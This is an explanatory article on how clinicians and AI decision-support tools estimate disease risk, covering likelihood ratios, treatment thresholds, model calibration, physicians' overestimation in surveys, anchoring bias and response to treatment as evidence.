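# Human oversight of AI decision support in clinical risk estimation

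## What a clinical risk estimate is

A clinical risk estimate is the probability that a patient has a disease, or will suffer some event such as a heart attack within a given time. Physicians sometimes state it as a number, but more often it is implicit in their decisions. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home without antibiotics has judged a bacterial infection unlikely enough to leave untreated. The estimate changes as the physician learns about the patient's symptoms, history, test results and response to treatment. Software now produces such estimates too. AI decision support refers to programs that give a clinician a risk estimate, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient.

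In a hypothetical case, a woman sees her family doctor with mild urinary symptoms. From these and her history, the doctor estimates a 20% probability of a bacterial infection. Several other conditions cause similar symptoms, and antibiotics work only if the cause is bacterial. A urine culture would show whether she has an infection, but it takes two to four days. The doctor can do a quick urine test and has to decide today whether to prescribe antibiotics.

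### Revising the estimate after a test

Two figures describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. The woman's test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used these values in a survey experiment with Danish primary care physicians, reported in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. They chose the values to match the leukocyte esterase dipstick, a real test that reacts to an enzyme from white blood cells.

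Neither figure answers the doctor's question. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, whereas the doctor wants the probability of disease in someone with a positive result, as Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, points out. To get from one to the other the doctor needs the pretest probability (the 20%) and a likelihood ratio. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define the likelihood ratio of a result as its probability in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. For the urine test:

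- positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.40 = 2
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3

The likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so 20% corresponds to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, then takes a very short form:

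post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the post-test odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability.

| Result | Pretest odds | Likelihood ratio | Post-test odds | Post-test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 1.50 = 33% |
| Negative | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.083 / 1.083 = 8% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women like this one, 200 have an infection, and 160 of them test positive. Of the 800 without an infection, 320 also test positive. So 160 of the 480 positive results, or a third, are correct.

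A positive result doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one cuts them to a third, because the test is more sensitive than specific. It is therefore better at ruling an infection out than at ruling one in. The reverse is true of the nitrite dipstick, which doctors usually read alongside it. Huang and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 90% for nitrite, which gives likelihood ratios of 4.7 and about 0.6. Deeks and Altman regard ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances, and neither dipstick test comes near those values. In their own example, a history of more than 40 pack-years of smoking (packs per day times years) does exceed the threshold, with a likelihood ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease. It raises a pretest probability of 10% to a post-test probability of 69%.

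What a test result means for a patient still depends on the probability of disease before the test. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. For an 80-year-old man with an assumed pretest probability of 80%, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed pretest probability of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. An error in the pretest probability therefore affects the final estimate. This matters because Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* that practitioners tend to overestimate the pretest probability.

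The rule has two weak points in practice. First, it treats the likelihood ratio as a fixed property of the test, which is only roughly true. Habibzadeh cites an umbrella review of 416 studies in which specificity fell as the disease became more common. Second, a doctor can use the post-test probability after one result as the pretest probability for the next, but multiplying the likelihood ratios in this way is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, make this assumption, as does much of the literature, and warn that real test results may be correlated.

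Suppose that after the woman's positive dipstick, an AI tool also gives a positive output with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two results are independent, her odds go from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, and her probability reaches 50%. If the tool only repeats the dipstick result, the second positive adds no information and her probability stays at 33%. Multiplying by the second ratio anyway would count the same evidence twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

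### When the estimate is high enough to treat

A probability does not settle what to do. For that the doctor also needs a treatment threshold, the probability above which treating does more expected good than harm. The derivation needs two quantities, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, spell out. Benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. Harm is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain from treating is

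p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm

At the threshold this gain is zero, so the odds p / (1 − p) equal harm / benefit, and therefore

treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose, for illustration, that antibiotics do two units of harm when unnecessary and three units of good when needed. The threshold for prescribing is then 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%. Even after a positive test, the woman's risk is 33%, so on these values the doctor should not prescribe.

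*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a threshold for testing to determine when a test is worth doing. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. The result can change the decision only between these two thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the lower limit as the pretest probability at which a positive result raises the probability just to the treatment threshold, and the upper limit as the one at which a negative result lowers it just to that threshold.

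For the urine test, this means running Bayes' rule backwards. The treatment threshold of 40% is odds of 2/3. Dividing by the positive likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 1/3, a testing threshold of 25%. Dividing by the negative likelihood ratio of 1/3 gives odds of 2, a test-treatment threshold of 67%. The formulas of Böttcher and Felder yield the same limits for a test that costs nothing and does no harm; any cost or harm narrows the range. At 20%, the woman is below this range, so her dipstick result cannot change the decision about antibiotics. If the doctor had initially put her at 30%, a positive result would have raised the estimate to 46% and led to a prescription. Two competent doctors might easily differ by ten percentage points in their first estimate, and here that difference determines whether the test can affect treatment.

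Harm and benefit are harder to determine than sensitivity. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report that calculated treatment thresholds are around 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation they give is that clinicians count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. If so, the gap is partly a disagreement about values, and a better estimate of the probability would not close it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold also changes as a patient improves or deteriorates. In a study de Rooij and colleagues describe, South African clinicians judged hypothetical patients with HIV, and their choices implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, against about 80% for a stable one.

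The formula is also limited to diseases that are either present or absent now. Many risk estimates concern a future event, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. In these cases, the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different threshold for them, which is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents half of the clots, and both outcomes are equally bad, treatment does more good than harm once the risk of a clot exceeds 4%.

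Software that issues an alert has a built-in threshold, even if nobody weighed harms and benefits in choosing it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. The common statistical practice of picking the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity assumes that the two matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. They translate thresholds into numbers of unnecessary treatments, so that 40% means accepting up to three for every two needed treatments, and 10% means accepting up to nine for every one. When clinicians from different countries discussed ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, their acceptable thresholds for more extensive surgery ranged from 5% to 40%.

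### Calibration and discrimination

Taking a 20% risk estimate at face value assumes that its source is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients given that estimate turn out to have the disease. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

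A model can rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities, because ranking depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, whose AUROC was 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing each of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. Conversely, a model that gives 20% to every woman with urinary symptoms, in a clinic where 20% of them have an infection, is right on average but can't distinguish the women who have an infection from those who don't.

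Poor calibration can change how many patients are treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that an earlier study had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, and would be chosen on that measure alone, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be selected for intervention using QRISK2-2011, compared with 206 using NICE Framingham.

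A model can also easily lose its calibration. One developed at a university hospital may overestimate risk at a regional hospital where the disease is rarer, and its calibration can shift over the years as referral patterns and treatments change. A model that is too complex for the amount of data used to develop it tends to give estimates that are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. Even so, studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery. Studies that check calibration after a hospital has started using a model are even rarer. One of them, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, examines whether calibration has shifted for particular groups of patients since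 the model went live.

### Two kinds of AI decision support

The systems in these examples are predictive models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that turn recorded patient data into a risk score. The inputs are fixed in advance, and the output is a number, or an alert when the number passes a cut-off. One example is the hypothetical AI tool in the experiment of Huang and colleagues, which uses earlier diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays to predict whether a urine culture will be positive or negative. Researchers can check such a model by comparing its scores with the outcomes of many patients.

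A language model is trained on text. It reads a description of the case and answers in words, sometimes with a probability. Huang and colleagues mention paperwork and retrieving guidelines among its uses in medicine, and note that developers may combine it with a predictive model. A clinician can also ask it directly what is wrong with a patient. If it answers that a bacterial infection is "possible but unlikely", that is also a risk estimate, but the clinician has to turn it into a number to compare it with a 40% threshold.

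Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, override or stop an AI system, though legal definitions are more specific. A physician can check a single answer against the case once, but a changing estimate needs to be checked again each time evidence arrives. To do this, the physician has to know what evidence the estimate already includes. For example, an estimate of 33% for the woman with urinary symptoms should change if it was made before her dipstick result, but not if it already includes that result.

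## How physicians revise risk after new symptoms and test results

The calculation for the woman with urinary symptoms takes a minute on paper, but few doctors do it in the consulting room. A physician who has seen many cases of pneumonia recognises fever, cough and faint breath sounds on one side as a pattern, without thinking about odds. When the pattern is unclear, the physician keeps a short list of possible diagnoses, called the differential, and reorders it as findings arrive. Morgan and colleagues cite an earlier study of diagnostic strategies in which only 10% of practitioners moved on from pattern recognition to probabilistic reasoning. One participant in their own survey said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

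Physicians can roughly follow Bayes' rule even when they revise risk without numbers. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* (Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño, 2016) analysed the answers of 68 residents (doctors in specialist training) at the University of Chicago. For each of five short cases, the residents divided 100% among five or six likely diagnoses and "none of the above". They then estimated how common each disease was among patients on their hospital's general medicine service. Residents who thought a disease was more common tended to rate it as more likely in the case. This relationship was positive for 21 of 27 diagnostic judgements, although only three were statistically significant on their own. The residents' frequency estimates were moderately accurate, correlating at about 0.6 on average with the hospital's billing data, and third-year residents did no better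 than first-years.

It is less clear whether physicians give their earlier beliefs enough weight after a test result. Rottman (2016), in *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate*, compared physicians' post-test judgements with the values implied by their own beliefs about the disease and the test. Brush, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept*, cite this work as evidence that these judgements depend strongly, and appropriately, on what physicians believe about the test. But Rottman and colleagues read the simpler before-and-after studies as showing that medical professionals underuse their own pretest beliefs. These readings can both be true, because a doctor can revise an estimate in the right direction after a test but by too much.

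### Two sources of error in a US survey

The survey by Morgan and colleagues distinguishes errors in practitioners' starting estimates from errors in how they revised them. Between June 2018 and November 2019, the researchers invited 723 primary care practitioners in seven US states and the District of Columbia, and 553 answered every question. These were 290 residents, 202 attending physicians (fully trained doctors) and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the range the researchers drew from published evidence.

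| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

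Every median estimate was higher than the evidence supports. To find out why, the researchers divided each respondent's post-test odds by their pretest odds, which gives the likelihood ratio the respondent had applied, knowingly or not.

| Test | Positive result: implied ratio (evidence) | Negative result: implied ratio (evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 4.8 (2.6) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Mammogram | 44.3 (13–33) | 1.0 (0.05–0.24) |
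| Exercise stress test | 21 (2.0–2.7) | 0.6 (0.5–0.6) |
| Urine culture | 9.0 (9.0) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The pneumonia case described a 35-year-old smoker with five days of productive cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. Respondents lowered their estimates by about the right amount after her negative X-ray. They started at 80%, or odds of 4, which a likelihood ratio of 0.33 reduces to odds of 1.3, or 57%. Their median answer was slightly lower, at 50%. Had they started at 25–42%, the same ratio would have given 10–19%, so the error was almost entirely in the starting estimate. After the negative X-ray, 72.5% of respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics.

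Respondents overestimated risk after a positive stress test in a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. Their median starting estimate of 10% was already too high, but even from there a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 2.0–2.7 should have raised it to only 18–23%. Respondents raised it to 70%, and 78.1% would have treated her for cardiac ischaemia. With mammograms, the typical respondent raised the estimate too much after a positive result and did not change it after a negative one.

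In a further question, the researchers supplied all the numbers. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 people, the test finds the one who is ill and also flags about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. The median answer was 95%, the same figure as the specificity. Poor knowledge of disease frequencies can't explain this error, because respondents were told the frequency.

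The median revision can be accurate even when many individual revisions are not. Across the whole sample, the median implied ratio for a positive urine culture matched the evidence exactly, but it was 5.1 among residents, 16.9 among attending physicians and 27 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Morgan and colleagues also caution that some revisions may look accurate only because the starting estimates were already high. This concern applies mainly to positive results, because an estimate of 80% has plenty of room to fall after a negative result.

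A doctor whose initial estimate is too high needs to know how common the disease is in such patients, while one who overreacts to a test needs to know how accurate the test is. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* (2024) offers some evidence that the first kind of knowledge is easy to supply. Researchers interviewed 25 intensive care doctors about Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal lung infection, in patients with weakened immune systems. The doctors overestimated its frequency by a median of 16 percentage points at first, but by only 2 after seeing the study's own data. Their overestimates after positive or negative tests also shrank. However, the researchers had only just shown them the data, so the interviews don't show whether the correction would last.

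### How far the objections reach

Critics of the US survey have questioned its reference values, sample and interpretation. A second survey helps address the first two criticisms. For *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul face to face between November 2021 and March 2022. They adapted the American cases and added cervical cancer, colorectal cancer and COVID-19. In all six cases, the physicians' median estimates exceeded the reference values before testing, after a positive result and after a negative one. For breast cancer after a positive mammogram, the median was again 50%, and the question with supplied numbers again produced an answer of 95%.

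The reference values for some of the diseases are weak. In the US study, the researchers searched the literature for the best evidence and a panel of physicians then settled the figures by consensus. The Istanbul team relied on guidelines and arrived at very different figures for pneumonia: 5% before an X-ray, 6.2% after a positive one and 4.1% after a negative one. These figures imply that an X-ray barely changes the probability of pneumonia, with likelihood ratios of about 1.3 and 0.8, compared with 2.6 and 0.3 in the US study. The Turkish physicians' starting estimate of 20% was four times their own study's reference value but below the US study's range of 25–42%. The cases were not identical, but the disagreement is large for a common disease. One of the Istanbul values for COVID-19 is also hard to believe, because a fall from about 50% to 0.04% after a negative swab would require a test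 that misses fewer than one infection in 1,000.

The other answers would still be wrong under any plausible change in the reference values. Both teams put the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram below 10%, and the answer to the question with supplied numbers can be calculated without a panel. Rottman and colleagues also describe an older study, by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in which doctors greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia compared with the results of patients' chest X-rays. The size of the error varies. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2023), a survey with 133 responses, the median baseline estimate was 20% and the evidence-based figure was 16%.

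More than half of the US respondents were residents, and the median respondent had practised for three years. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, cite a published comment by Kellner that attributes the overestimates to inexperience. The breakdown by profession gives little support to that explanation. Attending physicians' initial estimate for pneumonia was higher than residents', at 85% compared with 80%. They were closer to the evidence after a positive stress test, but their median estimate was still 60%. The Istanbul physicians had an average of 17 years' experience. Among the intensive care doctors, the five experts on Pneumocystis pneumonia also overestimated its probability.

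The objection is stronger when applied to setting, because many US respondents worked in academic practices, where patients tend to be sicker. Morgan and colleagues accept that this may have raised the estimates. Morgan told Healio, in *Primary care providers overestimate likelihood of disease before, after certain tests* (2021), that a nationwide study would give results "fairly close" to these, but none of the studies described here has tested this.

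In AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, David Larson, a radiologist who chaired the American College of Radiology's Commission on Quality and Safety, objected that clinicians may overestimate a probability and then correct for it when they decide on treatment. He said the survey's researchers had not asked about treatment, but they had, as the figures for antibiotics and cardiac treatment show. He is right, though, that the survey recorded what practitioners said they would do for hypothetical patients, so it did not observe any actual overtreatment.

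Nixon and colleagues give a more exact version of the idea that the stated number is not quite a probability. Perhaps respondents reported how strongly they felt they should act. A doctor who fears missing pneumonia more than prescribing needlessly would then give a higher number. On this hypothesis

stated odds = true odds × r

where r is the cost of undertreating divided by the cost of overtreating. The survey answers imply an r of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. From older research on physicians' attitudes, Nixon and colleagues estimate 14.7 for pneumonia, which is close. Their calculation assumes that the physicians' real beliefs about the disease were accurate, so it shows that the hypothesis is possible, and they say that only a clinical trial could test it.

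The formula limits what the hypothesis can explain. If r is the same before and after a test, it cancels out when the post-test odds are divided by the pretest odds. Fear of missing a disease could therefore explain the inflated starting estimate for pneumonia, but not an implied ratio of 21 after a positive stress test, unless the result also changed how bad missing the disease seemed. It also poorly explains the answer of 95% in the question with supplied numbers, which involves no patient or treatment.

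The hypothesis matters more for judging the treatment decisions. An r of 14.7 corresponds to a treatment threshold of 1 / (1 + 14.7), or about 6%. At that threshold, antibiotics are justified after a negative X-ray even if the probability of pneumonia is only 10–19%, so most of the respondents who would have prescribed them could defend the decision, even if they could not defend their probability estimate. Giving antibiotics after a positive urine culture, as 71.1% would have done, is harder to defend. The patient in that case was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Bacteria in the urine without symptoms seldom need treatment, and Nixon and colleagues point to guidelines that recommend against treating them in healthy people who are not pregnant.

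### Anchoring and the order of information

Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier estimate when new evidence justifies a larger change. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who described how even an arbitrary number can pull a later estimate towards it. In a hospital, the anchor may be a triage label, a preliminary test result or another clinician's first impression. Confirmation bias is a separate problem. It affects which evidence a person looks for and how they evaluate it, whereas an anchor is the reference point against which they interpret later evidence.

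A high estimate after a negative test does not by itself show anchoring. The US respondents who lowered their estimate from 80% to 50% after a negative X-ray revised it about as much as the test warranted. The unchanged 5% estimate after a negative mammogram fits the definition of anchoring better, although some respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely" both before and after the test.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. If two independent findings have likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/3, odds of 0.25 become 0.17 whichever comes first. A physician whose final estimate depends on the order has therefore made a mistake, unless the order also affected what evidence the physician collected. In practice it often does, since the first impression guides the choice of tests. *Three Cases of Biliary Disease Presenting With Chest Pain* describes a man who arrived with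 the label "suspected ACS", meaning acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Tests of his heart were negative on two separate visits, but the label still contributed to a delay in recognising the rising enzymes that pointed to his bile ducts. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* (2026) cites emergency medicine research that found such labels tend to persist through handovers and later visits.

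Case reports can't show how common anchoring on a first impression is, because doctors publish the cases that went wrong. Field evidence is also thin. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a literature review, found three studies on anchoring, two of which used interviews or other qualitative material. The third, by Lucas and colleagues, used a registry of patients whom emergency doctors had sent to ordinary wards and who needed intensive care within 48 hours. Where the diagnoses did not agree, anchoring was the most prominent bias in 2019. But the registry included only patients who had deteriorated, so it can't show how often relying on a first impression led to the right diagnosis.

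In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied a much larger and less selected group. They used records of 108,019 emergency department visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with congestive heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors can easily miss, both often cause breathlessness. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit. This entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, for example as "SOB/CHF", and gave only the symptom in the rest.

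The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, other illnesses, the severity and duration of heart failure, and several risk factors for a clot.

| Outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure (BNP) | 78.0% | 71.1% |
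| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

After 30 days, the rates of clots were nearly the same in both groups. The rate should have been lower in these patients if the note had been a good reason to suspect a clot less. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note steered physicians away from testing and delayed some diagnoses. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more. Even at the low end of that interval, these patients had only about a fifth fewer clots, but physicians tested them about a third less often.

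The evidence on delayed diagnosis is weaker than the evidence on testing. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure, so the unadjusted rate of 0.05% for emboli found in the department amounts to about two patients. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether the delays harmed anyone. The physician may have been responding to the patient rather than the note, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the physician the same thing. In a letter about the study, Aberegg and Graham pointed out that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers as anchors, not diagnoses. Ly and Song (2023) accepted this point in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

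If the note did have an effect, triage staff could record symptoms instead of diagnoses, an inexpensive change that Ly and colleagues suggest might reduce anchoring.

### Why related findings cannot simply be multiplied

A triage note that only repeats a diagnosis already in the patient's record adds no new evidence, and neither does an AI output that only repeats the dipstick result. The same problem is harder to see with symptoms. Suppose that 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of similar patients without pneumonia, so the likelihood ratio of fever is 3. Suppose also that fever makes the heart beat faster whatever its cause, so that 80% of feverish patients have a fast heartbeat, whether or not they have pneumonia, compared with 30% of patients without a fever.

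- With pneumonia, 48% have both signs (0.60 × 0.80) and 12% have only the fast heartbeat (0.40 × 0.30), so 60% have a fast heartbeat.
- Without pneumonia, 16% have both signs (0.20 × 0.80) and 24% have only the fast heartbeat (0.80 × 0.30), so 40% have a fast heartbeat.

Fever alone has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a fast heartbeat alone has a ratio of 60 / 40 = 1.5, so multiplying them gives 4.5. But the correct ratio for a patient with both signs is 48 / 16 = 3, because the heartbeat adds no information once the doctor knows about the fever. For a patient with a pretest probability of 25%, multiplication gives 60%, while the correct answer is 50%. Adding chills and sweating as if they were independent would raise the estimate further, though both may come from the same fever. Multiplication can also underestimate risk when two findings are each common in healthy people but rarely occur together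 except in the disease.

To avoid the error, a doctor would need to know how often each combination of findings occurs in patients with and without the disease. Five findings that are each either present or absent make 32 combinations. Rottman and colleagues showed that residents used their beliefs about how common a disease was, but could not show whether the residents used them to the right extent, because the likelihood of a particular combination of symptoms is so hard to quantify.

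Pattern recognition may have an advantage here. A physician who compares all of a patient's findings with those of earlier patients considers a fever and a fast heartbeat together, without multiplying anything. How well this works depends on which patients the physician has seen and how accurately the physician remembers them, and neither survey measured that.

### What the physician knows and the record lacks

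A physician at the bedside has information that no database contains. Doctors often judge the risk of a pulmonary embolism with the Wells score, which uses seven clinical factors. In the veterans' study, Ly and colleagues could find only four of them in the electronic records: an earlier clot, recent cancer, recent surgery and a fast heartbeat. The records did not reliably show whether a patient was coughing up blood or had visible signs of a clot in the leg. They also lacked information about swelling in both legs, which might suggest heart failure, and about what the triage nurse knew of the patient, such as repeated visits for the same problem.

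What a physician knows about a patient can justify an estimate that looks wrong to an outsider. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* explains that a person's prior, the probability they hold before seeing new evidence, depends on everything they already know and need not equal a published disease frequency. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 40% when the published figure is 20% may have noticed something about that patient which the figure doesn't reflect. This is unlikely to explain the estimates in the United States and Istanbul surveys, because every respondent read the same few lines and had no patient to examine. In a real emergency department, it is often a more likely explanation than error. Some of the patients whom physicians did not test for a clot probably had two swollen legs and a familiar history, but the records don't distinguish them from patients whose physicians had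 anchored on a label.

Physicians also learn things that affect the treatment threshold but not the probability. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that the threshold varies with the disease, its treatment, and the patient's tolerance of risk. A patient may say that she had a bad reaction to an antibiotic years ago, or that she can't come back on Thursday if she gets worse. Either remark can change the right decision while the probability of infection stays at 33%.

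## How the response to treatment changes the estimate

Suppose the doctor prescribes antibiotics for the woman with urinary symptoms, although her risk is only 33%, because she can't come back if she gets worse. A week later she calls to say she feels much better. This doesn't show that she had a bacterial infection, because many women without one would also have felt better by then.

Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnosis using "test of treatment"*, argue that doctors should regard the response to treatment as a diagnostic test, with false positives and false negatives like any other. Its likelihood ratio is

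chance of improving on the treatment with the disease / chance of improving on the same treatment without it

Suppose that 90% of women with an infection improve within a week on antibiotics, and that 60% of women whose symptoms have another cause improve while taking them.

| Outcome after a week | Likelihood ratio | Odds (0.50 before treatment) | Probability that she had an infection |
|---|---|---|---|
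| Improved | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Not improved | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.125 | 11% |

Even after a good recovery, she probably never had an infection. Of 1,000 women like her, 333 have an infection and 300 of them improve, but 400 of the 667 without an infection also improve. Only 300 of the 700 women who improve, or about 43%, therefore had an infection.

Failure to improve is stronger evidence here, because few infections persist on an antibiotic that works. But if many local bacteria resist the drug and only 70% of infected women improve, failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and lowers the probability of infection only to 27%. Glasziou and colleagues also list too low a dose and too short a course as causes of false negatives.

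This likelihood ratio requires a comparison of treated patients who have the disease with treated patients who don't, which a placebo-controlled trial does not usually provide. *Construction of a patient decision aid* cites a trial in which symptoms of urinary infection had gone within three days in 37% of patients on the antibiotic nitrofurantoin and 20% on placebo. These figures are evidence that the drug helps, but they don't give the likelihood ratio. Data comparing treated patients with and without the disease are rare. One exception is acid-suppressing drugs as a test for reflux, for which Glasziou and colleagues report a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 54% across five randomised trials, so improvement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 and failure to improve one of 0.4.

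### What else makes patients better

Many urinary symptoms clear up without antibiotics. *Natural history of uncomplicated urinary tract infection without antibiotics* (Hoffmann, Peiris and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the placebo groups of three trials. In two of them, 28% and 37% of the women had no symptoms after seven days. The third trial, unlike the other two, selected women with few bacteria in their urine, and 12 of its 20 placebo patients had no symptoms after four days. That is the same 60% as in the invented example, but 20 patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

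A larger study gives an upper limit for the likelihood ratio. *Antibiotic consumption and time to recovery from uncomplicated urinary tract infection* (Gadalla, Wise and colleagues, 2022) followed 413 women with urinary symptoms in four European countries for 14 days. The median time to recovery was seven days with antibiotics and nine without, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Of the 333 women who took antibiotics, 281 reported a full recovery. Cultures confirmed an infection in only 118 of the 333 and were negative in 206. Even if all 52 women who did not report recovery had negative cultures, 154 of the 206 (75%) must have reported it. The likelihood ratio of a reported recovery therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, which would raise a 33% estimate to 40% at most. The study excluded women who changed antibiotics because of resistant bacteria, and including them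 would probably have lowered the ratio further.

Regression to the mean can also look like a response to treatment. People often start treatment when a symptom or measurement is unusually bad. Part of that extreme value is due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to average even if nothing has changed. For example, in *Monitoring Cholesterol Levels*, Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial of 9,014 heart patients whose cholesterol averaged 5.65 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) before treatment. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 0.8 mmol/L between patients and about 0.4 mmol/L between measurements of the same patient a few weeks apart. Squaring these figures gives the variances, so chance accounts for about 0.16 / 0.64, or a quarter, of the variance between patients.

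If the values follow a normal distribution, a patient's true level is therefore likely to be a quarter of the way back from the measurement towards the average. For a patient from this group who measures 7.65, the likely true level is 7.15, so the next measurement would be 0.5 lower on average even without treatment. The drug in the trial, pravastatin, lowered cholesterol by an average of 1.16. In *Estimating an Individual's True Cholesterol Level and Response to Intervention*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1991) also point out that the range of likely true values is not symmetrical around an extreme measurement.

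Regression to the mean can also make a whole programme look more successful than it is. In *Association of Mobile-Enhanced Remote Patient Monitoring with Blood Pressure Control* (2026), the share of patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 62.4% to 90.1% after remote monitoring began. The study had no control group, and its researchers say regression to the mean may explain part of the rise. Doctors had also intensified the patients' medication, and the later readings came from home instead of the clinic. Any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the monitoring.

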